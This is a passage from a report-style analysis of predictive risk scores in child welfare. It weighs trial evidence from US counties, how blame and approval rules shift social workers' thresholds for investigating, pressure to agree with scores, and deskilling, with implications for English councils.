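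They looked for signs of this in the notes that teams typed during meetings. With the score available, notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059), and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about time, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate" (p = 0.039). The reduction in harm was concentrated in complex cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty, the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes or the child had recently been to hospital. That fits the theory, since better attention would change little in an obvious case.

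The evidence from the notes is suggestive at best. The researchers chose the word groups themselves, and a note shows only what somebody typed, which may differ from what the team considered. When they trained a model to predict from the notes' topics whether a team had seen a score, its AUC was only about 0.55, little better than guessing. The researchers also cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded teams to consider the family's history. A trial could test this by giving some teams a plain chronology instead of a score, but none of these studies did so.

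A team may have good reasons not to simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Many of those families already had open cases, and in the previous year the county had investigated 30 per cent of the children with the top score, so another visit might have added little. Grimon and Mills suggest that workers were partly judging how much an investigation would help, which is different from how much danger the child was in.

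The Northampton results look more like workers acting directly on the prediction, since the extra placements and services went to the children the model ranked highest. In StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, however, Baron describes the score as a nudge to pay particular attention to a family, "but not in any prescriptive way". Allegheny's default also concentrated investigations on the highest scores, while in the western county the scores mainly reassured teams about low-risk families.

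These differences may depend on who receives the score and what they can do next. A screening team decides whether to send someone to the house, whereas a supervisor reviewing cases may be able to arrange services or press for a placement. If scores help by getting workers to look more carefully at cases, a rough score may be good enough, and a well-designed case history might work as well. If they help by prompting workers to act on the highest scores, the model's errors matter much more, because a wrong prediction could contribute to a child's removal.

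### Whether the outcomes show less harm

According to StateScoop, Baron thinks the fall in later reports in Northampton indicates improved safety. That is plausible, because parents who receive useful help may stop doing whatever worried their neighbours. But reports can also fall for reasons that have little to do with the child's safety. Neighbours no longer see a child at home once the child is in foster care, and a teacher who already knows the family's social worker may ring her directly instead of making a new report.

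New reports can fall because more children enter care, even if nothing changes for those who stay at home. Suppose that 100 high-risk children each have a 40 per cent chance of a new report during the year if they stay at home, and no chance if they enter care. If the agency removes ten of them, it should expect 36 to have a new report. If a score leads it to remove 20, it should expect 32, a fall of 11 per cent. In Northampton, placements rose in the group with the highest scores, which could explain some of the fall in reports there. More services could also increase reports, since they bring more professionals into the home who might report a concern.

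In the Larimer trial, hospital visits linked to maltreatment fell, but later reports fell by only 5 per cent. Reports from the police, which investigators confirm relatively often, fell by 12.5 per cent, while reports from education staff rose by 7.6 per cent. None of these three changes in reports was statistically significant. Grimon and Mills conclude that the number of later reports is a noisy measure of a child's welfare.

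The agency does not create the hospital records, but they include ordinary accidents and illnesses, and they miss neglect that never brings a child to hospital. The most direct measure in the trial, maltreatment recorded by a doctor, was too rare to be informative. Parents could also avoid hospitals for fear of another report, which would make children look safer than they were. There is no clear sign of this in Larimer, where total hospital visits did not change significantly. The hospital results are therefore good evidence of fewer serious incidents, but they do not measure all maltreatment.

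Whether more foster placements count as a benefit depends on what would have happened to those children at home. Removal may protect a child from serious violence, but it also separates the child from parents, siblings and often a school. Some children could have stayed safely if their family had received help. According to a United Nations report cited by StateScoop, neglect allegations account for more than 75 per cent of American removals, and many of these stem from poverty, such as unstable housing or too little food. An increase in placements among high-scoring children shows that the agency acted on the score, but to show that the children benefited, researchers would need to follow their health, schooling and later stability, and ask the children themselves.

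Placement is an especially poor test of workers' decisions when it is also what the model predicts. If seeing a high score makes supervisors more willing to remove a child, the score helps cause the placement it predicted. The model will then look more accurate, and if developers retrain it on the new records, it will learn from decisions it influenced. Allegheny reduces this risk by hiding the score from investigators.

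### What would differ in England

No comparable trial in England appears to have been published. The pilots by Clayton and colleagues tested models on old cases without showing workers the predictions, so they could not measure how seeing the predictions would affect workers' decisions or the children.

The Larimer and western county results apply most closely to English intake teams that discuss each referral together. But these teams have options besides investigating or closing a case, so a score might change the kind of support a family receives without changing the number of investigations. Northampton County's rise in placements is a weaker guide because English courts apply their own threshold for a care order.

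For early help, the main uncertainty is whether families will accept the offer, and the American trials provide little evidence on this. A score could identify the right families and still not help them if the approach frightened them away. An English trial would need to record who accepted support, whether it helped, and who later came to the attention of child protection.

It would also need to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold, each group needs roughly

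n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

children, where p₁ and p₂ are the proportions with the outcome in the two groups. If 20 per cent of children would normally return to the council within a year, and a score cut this to 17 per cent, the trial would need about 5,200 children in total. Siblings tend to have similar outcomes, so the real requirement might be over 7,000. For an outcome that affects 2 per cent of children, the same proportional reduction would require more than 60,000 even before allowing for siblings. Most councils would have to run such a trial jointly.

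Larimer County's design would suit them better than Douglas County's, because a household keeps its original assignment if it is referred again. The use of hospital outcomes would be harder to copy, because researchers would need to link council and NHS records reliably, which is hardest in early help.

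## Defensive practice and the recorded flag

A risk score stays on file after the social worker decides. If the child later comes to serious harm, a reviewer can see that the family scored 19 out of 20 and that a named social worker closed the referral anyway. This gives staff a reason unrelated to the child to investigate a flagged family. The American trials can't show how often workers act for that reason, because they recorded workers' decisions but not their fears.

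### Caution, new information and self-protection

Defensive practice means choosing an action to protect the worker or agency from blame rather than because it is best for the child. Medicine has a similar idea. Hassanally (2022), in *A Narrative Review of Defensive Medical Practice in Psychiatry*, cites the 1985 House of Lords case *Sidaway*, which defined defensive medicine as doctors choosing the treatment that seems to protect them legally, even if they suspect another would be better for the patient. In one survey Hassanally cites, 21 per cent of psychiatrists in the North of England reported admitting patients whom community services could have looked after.

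Both definitions depend on the professional's reasons, which case records rarely show. Two social workers might open an enquiry into the same family, one out of concern for the child and the other to protect herself from a later investigation, and the council's database would contain identical entries.

Reasonable caution also produces investigations that find nothing. Missing serious abuse is usually much worse for a child than an unnecessary visit, so a worker who thought only of the child would still investigate some families in which harm was unlikely. A worker may also investigate because she learned something from the score. If a high score prompts her to recheck the records and she finds four old referrals under another surname, her estimate of the risk should go up. The decision is defensive when neither the evidence nor the child's interests call for an investigation, but she opens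 one to protect herself.

### Who gets blamed for which mistake

When agencies in England miss a child at risk, a formal review can follow. Wokingham Borough Council (2026) summarises the annual report of the Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel, the national body that examines the most serious cases. Between April 2024 and March 2025, agencies notified the panel of incidents in which abuse or neglect had killed or seriously harmed 360 children. The panel considered 274 rapid reviews, which are the first local examinations of how agencies dealt with a family. A child had died in 47 per cent of them. These reviews are meant to improve practice, not to punish anyone, but a worker who had closed a referral about one of the children might still feel punished.

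During the same twelve months, English councils carried out about 230,000 section 47 enquiries, most of which did not lead to a child protection conference. No national panel reviews the enquiries that end without one. Parents may complain, and the worker loses time she needed for other families. Most of the remaining harm is not to the worker but to the parents and children, who may stop trusting services.

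Agencies can also face public criticism for doing too much, as the Cleveland and Orkney inquiries into the removal of large numbers of children show. But it took many removals to prompt those inquiries, whereas one death can be enough. More than half of the 45 inquiry reports that Munro studied criticised professionals for missing the significance of known risk factors. A reviewer could make that criticism more easily if software had shown the risk on the worker's screen.

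### How a flag moves the threshold

The effect of blame can be written as a rule. Let p be the worker's estimate of the chance that the child will come to harm, C1 the cost to her of a needless investigation, and C2 the cost to her of a miss. If she closes the referral, her expected cost is p × C2. If she investigates, it is (1 − p) × C1. A worker who wanted only to minimise her own costs would investigate when

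p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

Suppose a social worker treats a missed case of harm as 9 times as bad as an unnecessary investigation. She then investigates when the chance of harm is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 per cent. She thinks a family has a 7 per cent chance of harm, so she closes the referral. Now a flag appears in the record. It gives her no new information, but it would make a missed case look much worse, so she treats one as 19 times as bad. Her estimate is still 7 per cent, but the threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 19), or 5 per cent, so she investigates the family.

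A low score can have the opposite effect. She would normally investigate if she thought another child had a 15 per cent chance of harm. But with a score of 2 in the file, she could tell a later reviewer that the software had also rated the family as low risk. If this defence reduces C2 from 9 to 4, her threshold rises to 20 per cent and she closes the referral.

| What is on file | C1 | C2 | Threshold | Worker's estimate | Decision |
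|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 1 | 9 | 10% | 7% | Close |
| Risk flag | 1 | 19 | 5% | 7% | Investigate |
| No score | 1 | 9 | 10% | 15% | Investigate |
| Low score | 1 | 4 | 20% | 15% | Close |

These costs are invented, and real workers also care about the children. The rule is useful because it separates the effect of blame from the effect of information, which changes p. If the flag had alerted the worker to an incident she had missed, and she had raised her estimate from 7 to 12 per cent, she would have investigated with her threshold still at 10 per cent.

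The rule also shows why more investigations are not necessarily worse for children. The right threshold comes from putting the harms to the child and family into the formula instead of the consequences for the worker. If a miss is 19 times as bad for the child and family as a needless investigation, the right threshold is 5 per cent. A worker using 10 per cent was investigating too few families, and the flag has led her to correct this, though for a bad reason. If a miss is only nine times as bad, the right threshold is 10 per cent, and investigating families between 5 and 10 per cent does more harm than good on average. People who disagree about whether flags make workers too defensive may actually disagree about this ratio, which no dataset can settle.

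Using a low score to justify closing a case would be harder to notice than an unnecessary investigation, since nobody visits the family. There is little evidence on how often it happens. The teams in the western American county that investigated fewer low-risk families once they had scores may have had good reason to be reassured. Neither the Douglas County recordings nor Allegheny's records suggest that workers routinely closed referrals because the score was low.

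### Allegheny's default and approval rules

Rittenhouse and colleagues describe the rules Allegheny County attaches to its scores. The rules cover reports that staff are free to close, most of which allege neglect. The call screener reads the allegations and the family's history, then runs the tool. If the score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or younger, the screen shows a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of the number. The referral then goes to investigation by default, and nobody can close it without a supervisor's explicit approval.

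A "Low Risk Protocol" notice appears if the score is below 11 and no child is under 12. It recommends closing the referral, but the screener can investigate anyway without approval. In the early period, only 4 per cent of referrals qualified. For all other referrals, the screener sees the number and there is no default. The county has changed the ages and cut-offs over time.

The rules make it harder to close a high-scoring case than to investigate a low-scoring one, just as screeners already risk more blame for wrongly closing a case than for investigating one needlessly. The rules also changed what the county could check. Before August 2016, screeners could open the same records on a family, but they had little guidance on using them, and the county couldn't confirm that anyone had looked. A screener who overlooked an old foster placement in 2015 could plausibly say she had been too busy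 to find it, but that excuse would be much weaker after a high-risk notice.

The approval rule could change decisions even if nobody feared blame. Let k be the trouble of obtaining approval, which the worker has to take whenever she closes a high-scoring referral, whether the child is safe or not. The threshold becomes

p > (C1 − k) / (C1 + C2)

With costs of 1 and 9 and a k of 0.5, this comes to 5 per cent, the same threshold as when the flag raised C2 to 19. A researcher who saw only that workers had begun investigating the family at 7 per cent could not tell whether they feared an inquiry or wanted to avoid a conversation with the supervisor. Approval might also make the worker less afraid, because the supervisor now shares responsibility for the closure. If that reduced C2 to 4, the threshold would return to 10 per cent.

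De-Arteaga and colleagues found that investigations became more common at the top of Allegheny's scale. But investigations didn't rise overall, as they should have if the tool had made the whole office more defensive. In the simplest of Rittenhouse and colleagues' comparisons, the share of referrals that led to an investigation fell by about 4 percentage points for Black children and by 0.7 points for white children, though the smaller drop could be chance.

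Limited staffing might conceal some defensive decisions in those totals, because each extra investigation of a flagged family left less time for the others. But the pattern of errors is consistent with better targeting. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that the fall in missed cases came from high-risk referrals and the fall in unnecessary investigations from low- and medium-risk ones. Some workers may still have followed the high-risk notice out of fear, but on average the changes do not suggest that the agency was protecting itself at families' expense.

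The county also limits how many workers any such fear can affect. Investigators work in separate regional offices and do not see the score, so they can decide to leave a child at home without knowingly contradicting it.

Larimer County offers a clearer test of whether a high score alone makes workers investigate, because it had no default. Its teams usually recorded the score when they could see one, so a reviewer could have found it later, yet *Better Together?* reports no rise in investigations of high-scoring children. This is the best measured evidence against the claim that a high score on file leads to more investigations. It does not rule out defensive decisions, since fear could have kept some cases open while better information led the teams to close others. Deciding as a team may also make each member less afraid of being blamed alone.

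### Pressure to agree with the score

For most workers, a manager noticing how often they disagree with the software is a more immediate prospect than blame after a tragedy. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) studied this at the Allegheny hotline in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, about five years after the tool's launch. Over two visits in two weeks, they spent about 37.5 hours watching and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. The staff thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers asked questions between calls.

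How much screeners and supervisors relied on the score depended partly on the pressures and incentives they perceived in the organisation. It also depended on what information they had about a family that the software lacked, how they rated the tool's abilities against their own, and whether they thought it was predicting the right thing. The last of these gives a worker a professional reason to disagree, because the tool predicts whether a child will leave home within two years, while a screener may be trying to decide whether the child is safe this week.

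The screener makes a recommendation, and the supervisor receives it with the score and a report on the case, then makes the final decision. The supervisor can therefore see when a screener disagrees with the score. The county calls a score of 18 or more a "mandatory" screen-in, but a supervisor can still close the case by going through an override process.

Pressure to agree with the score and fear of missing a child both lead social workers to investigate high-scoring cases, but they affect low-scoring cases differently. Someone who wants to match the software will close them, whereas someone who fears an inquiry may investigate many of them too. A council could discourage staff from matching the score by not judging them on how often they override it, but that would not reduce investigations driven by fear of an inquiry.

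The interviews are good evidence that workers felt the organisation's expectations when they used the tool, but not of how many decisions those expectations changed. The researchers observed only 21 recommendations or decisions made with the tool, seven by call screeners and 14 by two supervisors, and staff may behave differently with a researcher beside them. After five years of use, the tool was still a source of tension for many workers, so they had not simply come to defer to it.

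A companion study by some of the same researchers, GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), suggests that workers continued to disagree with the score often enough to reduce the racial disparities in the tool's recommendations. One worker objected that a prison sentence from ten years ago had no bearing on the family's present situation. Rittenhouse and colleagues point out that the study compares real decisions with a theoretical system in which the software decides alone, which the county never intended. This is a fair objection to using the study to measure the tool's effect on disparities, but not to the finding that staff often departed from the score.

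English councils have no equivalent of Allegheny's default, so its effect on decisions does not apply to them. But the pressure that staff described could exist wherever managers can see both the score and the decision. An English team manager who asked for a written explanation whenever someone closed a flagged case would create a version of the approval rule, perhaps unintentionally.

### What English practitioners report

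Eileen Munro later led a government review of child protection in England, which concluded that organisational cultures were making defensive practice more likely. Whittaker and Havard (2015), in *Defensive practice as ‘fear-based’ practice*, followed this up by exploring what defensive practice looked like day to day, using three focus groups with a total of ninety final-year social work students.

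According to National Elf Service's *Something old, something new*, a summary of the study, the students described defensive practice as "part of the culture" of an agency, or as something practitioners picked up from colleagues without questioning it, rather than as a deliberate choice. It could affect how workers engaged with families as well as how they protected themselves on paper. If this is right, many workers who practise defensively would not say so, because they see it as how the office handles such cases. An office that always opens an enquiry on a flagged family could pass the habit on to new staff who had never thought about blame.

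Students can notice habits that experienced staff no longer see, but they have seen less practice and carry less responsibility. Focus groups averaging thirty people also make it easy for participants to echo one another. The study shows that new entrants to the profession recognised defensive practice, but we can't use it to estimate what share of decisions are defensive.

Community Care's *Two-thirds of social workers say their practice is influenced by fear* reports a survey about fear of the media. One practitioner described the constant pressure of "covering yourself" and said they and others kept notepads by their beds for tasks that came to mind at night. The two-thirds figure is striking, but "influenced" could include a worker who writes fuller notes or keeps her social media private as well as one who investigates a family unnecessarily.

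This research shows that English practitioners are familiar with the fear of blame and that some believe it shapes their work, but it does not connect that fear to risk flags. The closest British evidence is from Snow's study, in which one practitioner deferred to five flags in an invented case. Snow thought the practitioner's answer might reflect caution. It could also reflect defensive practice or a sensible belief that five warnings were worth checking, and a single answer is not enough to tell which.

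In England, early help may be especially prone to defensive practice because parents can refuse the help. If a family support worker offers help to a flagged family and the parents say no, the record contains both a warning and a refusal. Closing the case would then look worse than if nobody had flagged the family, so the worker might refer them for a statutory assessment even though nothing about the children had changed. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how often it happens.

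An experiment could isolate the effect of blame without involving real families. Researchers would give social workers the same invented case and score, but tell half that the score would stay on record with their name and the other half that it would be deleted after the decision. Any difference between the two groups' decisions would then come from the record. If 40 per cent of workers chose to investigate when the score was to be deleted, researchers would need about 385 workers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 50 per cent when it was to be kept. A third group with no score would show how much the score itself affected decisions.

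### The rise in section 47 enquiries

National statistics do not clearly confirm that English practice has become more defensive. According to the Department for Education's *Children in need* (2025), councils carried out 14.7 per cent more section 47 enquiries in the year to March 2025 than in the year to March 2020, and the 2025 figure was the highest since the series began in 2013. But initial child protection conferences fell by 6.9 per cent over the same five years.

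| Year to March | Section 47 enquiries | Initial conferences | Conferences per 100 enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 201,000 | 77,470 | 39 |
| 2021 | 198,790 | 72,580 | 37 |
| 2022 | 217,800 | 73,790 | 34 |
| 2023 | 225,400 | 74,380 | 33 |
| 2024 | 224,520 | 72,250 | 32 |
| 2025 | 230,590 | 72,100 | 31 |

In 2013 there were 47 conferences for every 100 enquiries. Referrals fell by 1.6 per cent between 2020 and 2025, so they do not explain the recent rise in enquiries. Enquiries per 100 referrals rose from 31 to 36. The number of enquiries minus the number of conferences, a rough count of enquiries that went no further, grew from about 123,500 to 158,500.

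The conference figure is an imperfect measure of confirmed harm. A council should hold a conference if an enquiry substantiates the concerns and the child is still at risk. If a father has hit his son but has since left and has no contact with the family, the enquiry may confirm the harm without leading to a conference. The share of enquiries that confirm harm is therefore probably higher than 31 per cent, but the official series does not report it directly.

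A lower threshold for opening enquiries would reduce the share that led to conferences, because the added families would on average be at lower risk. It would not reduce the number of conferences, because councils would still investigate all the families they investigated before. But councils held 5,370 fewer conferences in 2025 than in 2020, so defensive enquiries could be at most part of the explanation. Something else must have changed, such as the kinds of concern that reach councils, the help families receive during an enquiry, or how readily councils call a conference.

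Risk flags could explain very little of the national trend. The share of enquiries leading to a conference was already falling after 2013, when few councils had predictive tools. If about one in ten councils now use them, and those councils carried out a tenth of the enquiries in 2020, their enquiries would have had to rise to about two and a half times their 2020 level to produce the whole national increase since then. Most English tools are also designed for early help, not child protection investigations.

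Local figures would be more informative. The Department for Education's *C4 Section 47s and Initial Child Protection Conferences by local authority* (2025) gives both counts for each council from 2013 to 2025. Researchers could compare councils that introduced a predictive tool with similar councils that did not, before and after the launch. If flags encouraged defensive enquiries, enquiries should rise faster in the councils with tools, while conferences stayed about the same. Researchers would need to know which councils used which tools and when, but there is no complete public list.

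### Flags seen by schools, police and health staff

Most people who raise concerns about a child work outside children's social care. The police made 28 per cent of referrals in the year to March 2025 and schools made 21 per cent, according to the Department for Education. If a teacher sees a flag and contacts the council, the school has made a referral. A duty worker at the council then decides separately, under a different legal test, whether to open a section 47 enquiry. A rise in referrals is therefore not evidence that social workers have become more defensive.

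An outside professional may have more reason to act defensively than a social worker. For a teacher, a needless referral may mean little more than a phone call and an awkward meeting with the parents, and once she has made it, the council has to decide what to do. If her C1 is 0.2 and her C2 is 9, her threshold is just over 2 per cent, even without a flag. If a flag raised C2 to 19, the threshold would fall to about 1 per cent. A needless referral might be much worse for a teacher who depends on the parents' cooperation every day, so her C1 would be higher.

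Shared flags can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the eight-year-old boy's teacher notices nothing new but refers him because she sees that software has flagged him. The duty worker receives the referral, opens the same system and sees the flag. She may treat these as two independent warnings, although the referral was based only on the flag. Asking the teacher what she had seen herself, and whether she would have called without the flag, would help the worker avoid counting it twice.

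The claim that flags cause defensive referrals in England is based on testimony and on reasoning of this kind, not on measurement. The official statistics record the source of each referral but not whether the referrer had seen a flag. In the year to March 2025, 37 per cent of referrals either ended without an assessment or led to one that found the child was not in need. That proportion has stayed above a third since 2015, so there is no sign of a surge in unnecessary referrals as councils began to link their data. However, the national figure would not reveal a small increase in the few areas where schools or police can see predictions.

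Referrals and council decisions may soon be harder to tell apart. According to the Department for Education's *Improving help and child protection*, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 creates duties to set up multi-agency child protection teams in every council area. Professionals from different agencies may then discuss the same flag before anyone makes a formal decision. If these teams recorded who first raised the concern, what that person had observed and whether they had already seen a flag, councils could begin to count how many cases started with the software alone.

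## Deskilling and the growth of expertise

Deskilling means losing professional skill, or failing to acquire it, because a tool or procedure does part of the work. A case file can't show whether this has happened. If a social worker rightly investigates a family with a risk score of 19, the file looks the same whether she weighed the evidence herself or no longer knows how to. To find out, someone would have to test how well she judges cases without the score.

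### Three different claims

People who say that risk scores deskill social workers may mean that experienced workers get worse at judging cases, or that new workers never become good at it. They may also mean that workers judge cases as well as ever but have less freedom to act on their judgment. These problems have different remedies. Experienced workers might regain their skill by practicing without the score, and closer supervision might help new workers, but workers who lack only discretion need rules that let them use their judgment.

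| Claim | Whom to test | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced workers lose skill | Staff who judged cases before the tool arrived | Without the score, they do worse than they used to, while similar staff who never had the tool do not |
| New workers never acquire skill | Staff who started after the tool arrived | Without the score, they do worse than equally experienced staff who trained without one |
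| Workers lose discretion | Staff at any stage | They judge test cases as well as before, but their real decisions go against their own recorded views |

A new worker who trains with a risk score may learn less than she would have without it, and this is particularly easy to miss if she still improves. Suppose she gets 60 of 100 test cases right when she starts and 70 two years later, while similar recruits who trained without a score go from 60 to 80. She and her manager would both see progress, but she has improved only half as much as the other recruits. Deciding which answers are right also takes care, because in most child protection cases the nearest thing to a correct answer is what a panel of experts would agree on.

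### Judgment that workers cannot use

The best evidence is on the loss of discretion. Much of it concerns Structured Decision Making (SDM), an American set of forms for child protection decisions. One is an actuarial tool that scores each family on factors such as earlier reports, drug use and mental health, and puts the family in a risk band. In *The goldilocks problem*, Bosk and Feely (2020) compared how two American states used this form.

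*The Goldilocks Problem* (Bosk, 2017), an earlier conference paper apparently on the same research, describes interviews with 66 frontline workers, 35 in one state and 31 in the other. In the first state, the score determined what happened to a family once the agency had substantiated maltreatment. About two-thirds of the workers there were unhappy with this policy, and a third ignored it. According to UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?*, an account from Feely's university, some workers raised or lowered scores until the predicted risk matched their own view of the family.

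In the second state, workers had to complete the form, but the policy did not explain how the form should affect their decisions. Most relied on their own judgment and on talking to their supervisors. They were satisfied with the arrangement, but most told Bosk that the form had little or no effect on their decisions. The state therefore gained little of the consistency the form was meant to bring.

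Workers in the first state altered scores to fit their own judgment. This is good evidence that they had lost discretion and, because they still had a judgment to act on, some evidence that they had not lost skill. It does not show that they were right, since the researchers did not check whether the workers' own views predicted harm better than the scores they altered. Meehl would have expected their views to predict it less well.

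Bosk and Feely trace the problem to the form itself. Its developers wanted agencies to combine the score with professional judgment but gave very little guidance on how. The two are hard to combine because an actuarial tool is based on correlations, whatever their causes, whereas social workers learn to ask why something is happening. A mother's depression adds to her score, for example, even if her worker can see that she takes her medication and copes well.

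The findings apply only partly to predictive risk models. A worker who fills in a form can change her answers, but she cannot do this when the software takes its information from databases. She must either override the score openly or go along with it. A predictive model with a strict rule attached would therefore give workers less discretion than workers had in the first state. English tools do not usually have such a rule, so English workers' position is probably closer to that of workers in the second state.

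Discretion does not guarantee good judgment either. *An evaluation of the racial equity of the actuarial Family risk assessment* (Jenkins and Tilbury, 2024) examined the cases of 17,851 children investigated by the authorities in Queensland, Australia, in 2018. Workers there had to complete a version of the same SDM form but could depart from its recommendation. Among children who had no further investigation within a year, the form had wrongly recommended intervention for 49 per cent of Indigenous children and 32 per cent of others. Workers' discretion did not correct this imbalance. A further investigation is only a proxy for harm, but the result suggests that workers who are free to disagree with a tool may still not recognise its errors.

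### What new workers learn

Queensland introduced the SDM risk form across the state in 2006. Within the next few years, Philip Gillingham, a social work researcher, conducted an ethnographic study of how practitioners used it in their everyday work. Gillingham (2009) found that they did not use the form to make decisions and saw it as "just another form to fill in". In a second article, Gillingham and a colleague examined four SDM tools that staff used when taking in and investigating reports. Staff did not use the tools as the designers had intended, and the tools tended to undermine the development of expertise.

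The tools had more to do with accountability than with helping social workers make decisions. According to the blog post *Why are changes made in child protection* (2014), the reforms responded to a call for tools to "regulate, standardize and record" frontline decisions. Gillingham found that the tools had no discernible effect on consistency. A completed form can still serve as a record, even if it played no part in the decision.

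Although nobody used the forms to make decisions, Gillingham's *Decision-making tools and the development of expertise in child protection practitioners* (2011) concludes that the tools "may impair" professional development. It stresses the importance of how an organisation regards its tools in relation to its staff's expertise. If managers treat a completed form as good work, new staff will learn to complete forms, which the article's subtitle calls "breeding workers who are good at ticking boxes". Newcomers may also welcome a form because it sets out what to do before they know themselves, and then have less reason to work it out. This account is plausible and based on close observation, but it lacks a comparison with new workers who trained without the tools.

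Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, describe newcomers learning something else. Over two years at a private non-profit agency in Wisconsin, they observed 80 meetings and interviewed 20 staff. The agency had to use an assessment called CANS (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths). A caseworker rates a foster child on 104 items, and software uses the ratings to recommend mental health services, choose a level of foster home and set the carers' pay. CANS doesn't predict maltreatment, as the risk models used at hotlines do, but it does turn a worker's knowledge of a child into a number that affects the child's care.

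New caseworkers learned from experienced colleagues how to adjust the ratings without attracting attention. Carers' pay fell when a child's behaviour improved, so staff sometimes exaggerated a child's needs to stop a good placement from collapsing. They also corrected for things the software missed. One consultant described a child who became severely ill around the holidays every year. CANS covered only the previous 30 days, so staff raised the ratings before the holidays. The experienced workers clearly still understood the children, but part of what they taught newcomers was how to work around the software.

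The same agency had built a tool, 7ei (short for "seven essential ingredients"), that seemed to help new staff. Teams use it to score a case in seven areas, such as the child's relationships and whether carers understand the effects of trauma, and then track how the scores change. Experienced staff attend the scoring meetings to advise newer colleagues, and only one person in each team learns the scoring rules, so the others can concentrate on the family. A supervisor told Saxena and Guha that caseworkers often worked through the seven areas without realising it, as people do once a skill is familiar.

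The agency invested heavily in meetings, training and supervision, and social workers may have learned more from these than from the scores. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees had at least five years' experience, so the study mostly records what senior staff believed newcomers were learning.

### New and experienced screeners in Allegheny County

Allegheny County's records can be used to compare staff who learned to screen calls before the county had a risk-scoring tool with staff who learned with one. Cheng and Chouldechova (*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, 2022) analysed 28,736 referrals that staff were free to close, from December 2016 to December 2019. They classed 11 screeners as senior because each had handled at least 300 referrals before the tool's launch and at least 300 after it. Another 16 were junior, having started after the launch, and 49 were temporary or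 occasional staff.

Senior screeners sent far more families for investigation than junior screeners did at the same score. For families with a score of 13, close to the average, the gap was about 12 percentage points. Part of it reflected differences in the referrals, the time of year and the supervisors. Once the researchers allowed for these, the remaining gap in percentage points was

gap = 9.95 − 0.31 × score

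Senior screeners were more likely than junior ones to investigate, by about 10 percentage points for a family that scored 1, 7 points for a score of 10 and 4 points for a score of 20. The gap narrows because junior screeners followed the score a little more closely. Each extra point on the score was associated with a rise of about 1.1 percentage points in a junior screener's likelihood of investigating, compared with 0.8 for a senior one.

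The juniors had less experience than the seniors and had also never screened calls without a score, so the difference between the groups does not establish that the juniors had come to depend on the tool. Researchers could separate the two factors by comparing first-year screeners from before and after the launch. Inexperience alone does not explain the pattern well, because temporary staff followed the score about as closely as seniors did. Some supervisors also said they gave more complex cases to experienced staff, which could account for part of the gap.

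The seniors' higher rate of investigation does not mean that their judgment was better. They may have recognised dangers that the juniors missed, or they may have sent social workers to families who did not need a visit. Cheng and Chouldechova had no reliable record of which children came to harm, and they say that they studied patterns in decisions, not their quality.

They came closer to testing skill when they examined a software fault that had made many of the county's scores too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues had suggested that screeners might have coped with the fault because many had learned the job before the tool existed. If so, seniors should have coped better than juniors. But among referrals without a mandatory flag, juniors were 15 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low than when it was correct. The figure was 14 points for both seniors and temporary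 staff, and the differences between the groups could easily have arisen by chance.

This is the best evidence against the claim that people who learn with a score cannot judge cases without it. It covers a narrow skill, since the fault was often visible in the county's records. It also comes from the tool's first two years, when juniors worked alongside colleagues who remembered how to work without the tool. Later juniors might have no such colleagues to learn from.

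### Experienced staff and turnover

There is much less evidence on whether experienced workers lose skill. None of the researchers in Queensland, Wisconsin or Allegheny tested the same people's unaided judgment before and after a tool arrived. Senior workers in Allegheny had not become more dependent on the score than their junior colleagues, but their own skill could still have declined slowly.

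An agency can lose skill when experienced people leave, even if no individual worker becomes less skilled. Bosk links the strict state's policy to burnout and problems keeping staff, and Saxena and Guha argue that risk assessments have made turnover worse. Most case managers at the Wisconsin agency left within two years, and Saxena and Guha cite research finding that caseworkers need about that long to learn the job.

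Staff turnover can make an office less experienced even if no individual worker becomes less able. Suppose that people leave at random and newcomers replace them. If 20 per cent leave each year, about 64 per cent of the staff will have at least two years' experience (0.8 × 0.8). If an unpopular rule raised departures to 30 per cent, that share would fall to 49 per cent. It is unclear how much risk-scoring tools contribute to real turnover. The evidence for a link comes largely from workers' own accounts, and low pay and heavy caseloads also drive people out.

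Some of what looks like lost skill may be a change in what the job requires. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, point out that public sector workers are learning to interpret algorithmic outputs, and that accounts of professional expertise leave these skills out. It is useful for a screener to know that most children with a score of 20 will stay at home, but this can't replace knowing how to talk to a frightened child.

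### Standardised recording in England

People in England were arguing about similar problems before councils tried predictive models. In the 2000s, the government promoted the Integrated Children's System, a standard way to record assessments, plans and reviews on computer. White, Wastell and colleagues studied the system for two years. In *When policy o'erleaps itself* (2010), they concluded that it disrupted practice because it was an attempt to micromanage social workers through a centrally prescribed model and rigid performance targets.

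Social workers feared that the IT system took time away from families. CYP Now's *Social workers' time is wasted on 'complex and repetitive' IT system* reports that social workers in focus groups run by Loughborough University in 2007–08 said they worked an average of ten hours a week beyond their contracts. Social workers had given the same figure in 2001–02, so the new system had not reduced their hours, but had not clearly increased them either.

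*Technology, evidence and professional practice*, which draws on an evaluation of the system in England and Wales, found that professional discretion persisted under standardisation and took more varied forms. It also found that the system distanced workers from the people using the service, so workers could keep some discretion while knowing less about the families they were deciding about.

*The Munro Review of Child Protection* (Munro, 2011), a government review, gave these complaints official weight. It concluded that rules, targets and local procedures had become so extensive that they limited practitioners' ability to focus on children. It also concluded that keeping records to prove compliance had become too dominant, that the importance of forming relationships with families had become obscured, and that the system paid too little attention to developing expertise. The review supports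 the claims about lost discretion and poor learning, but is less informative about whether experienced workers had lost skills.

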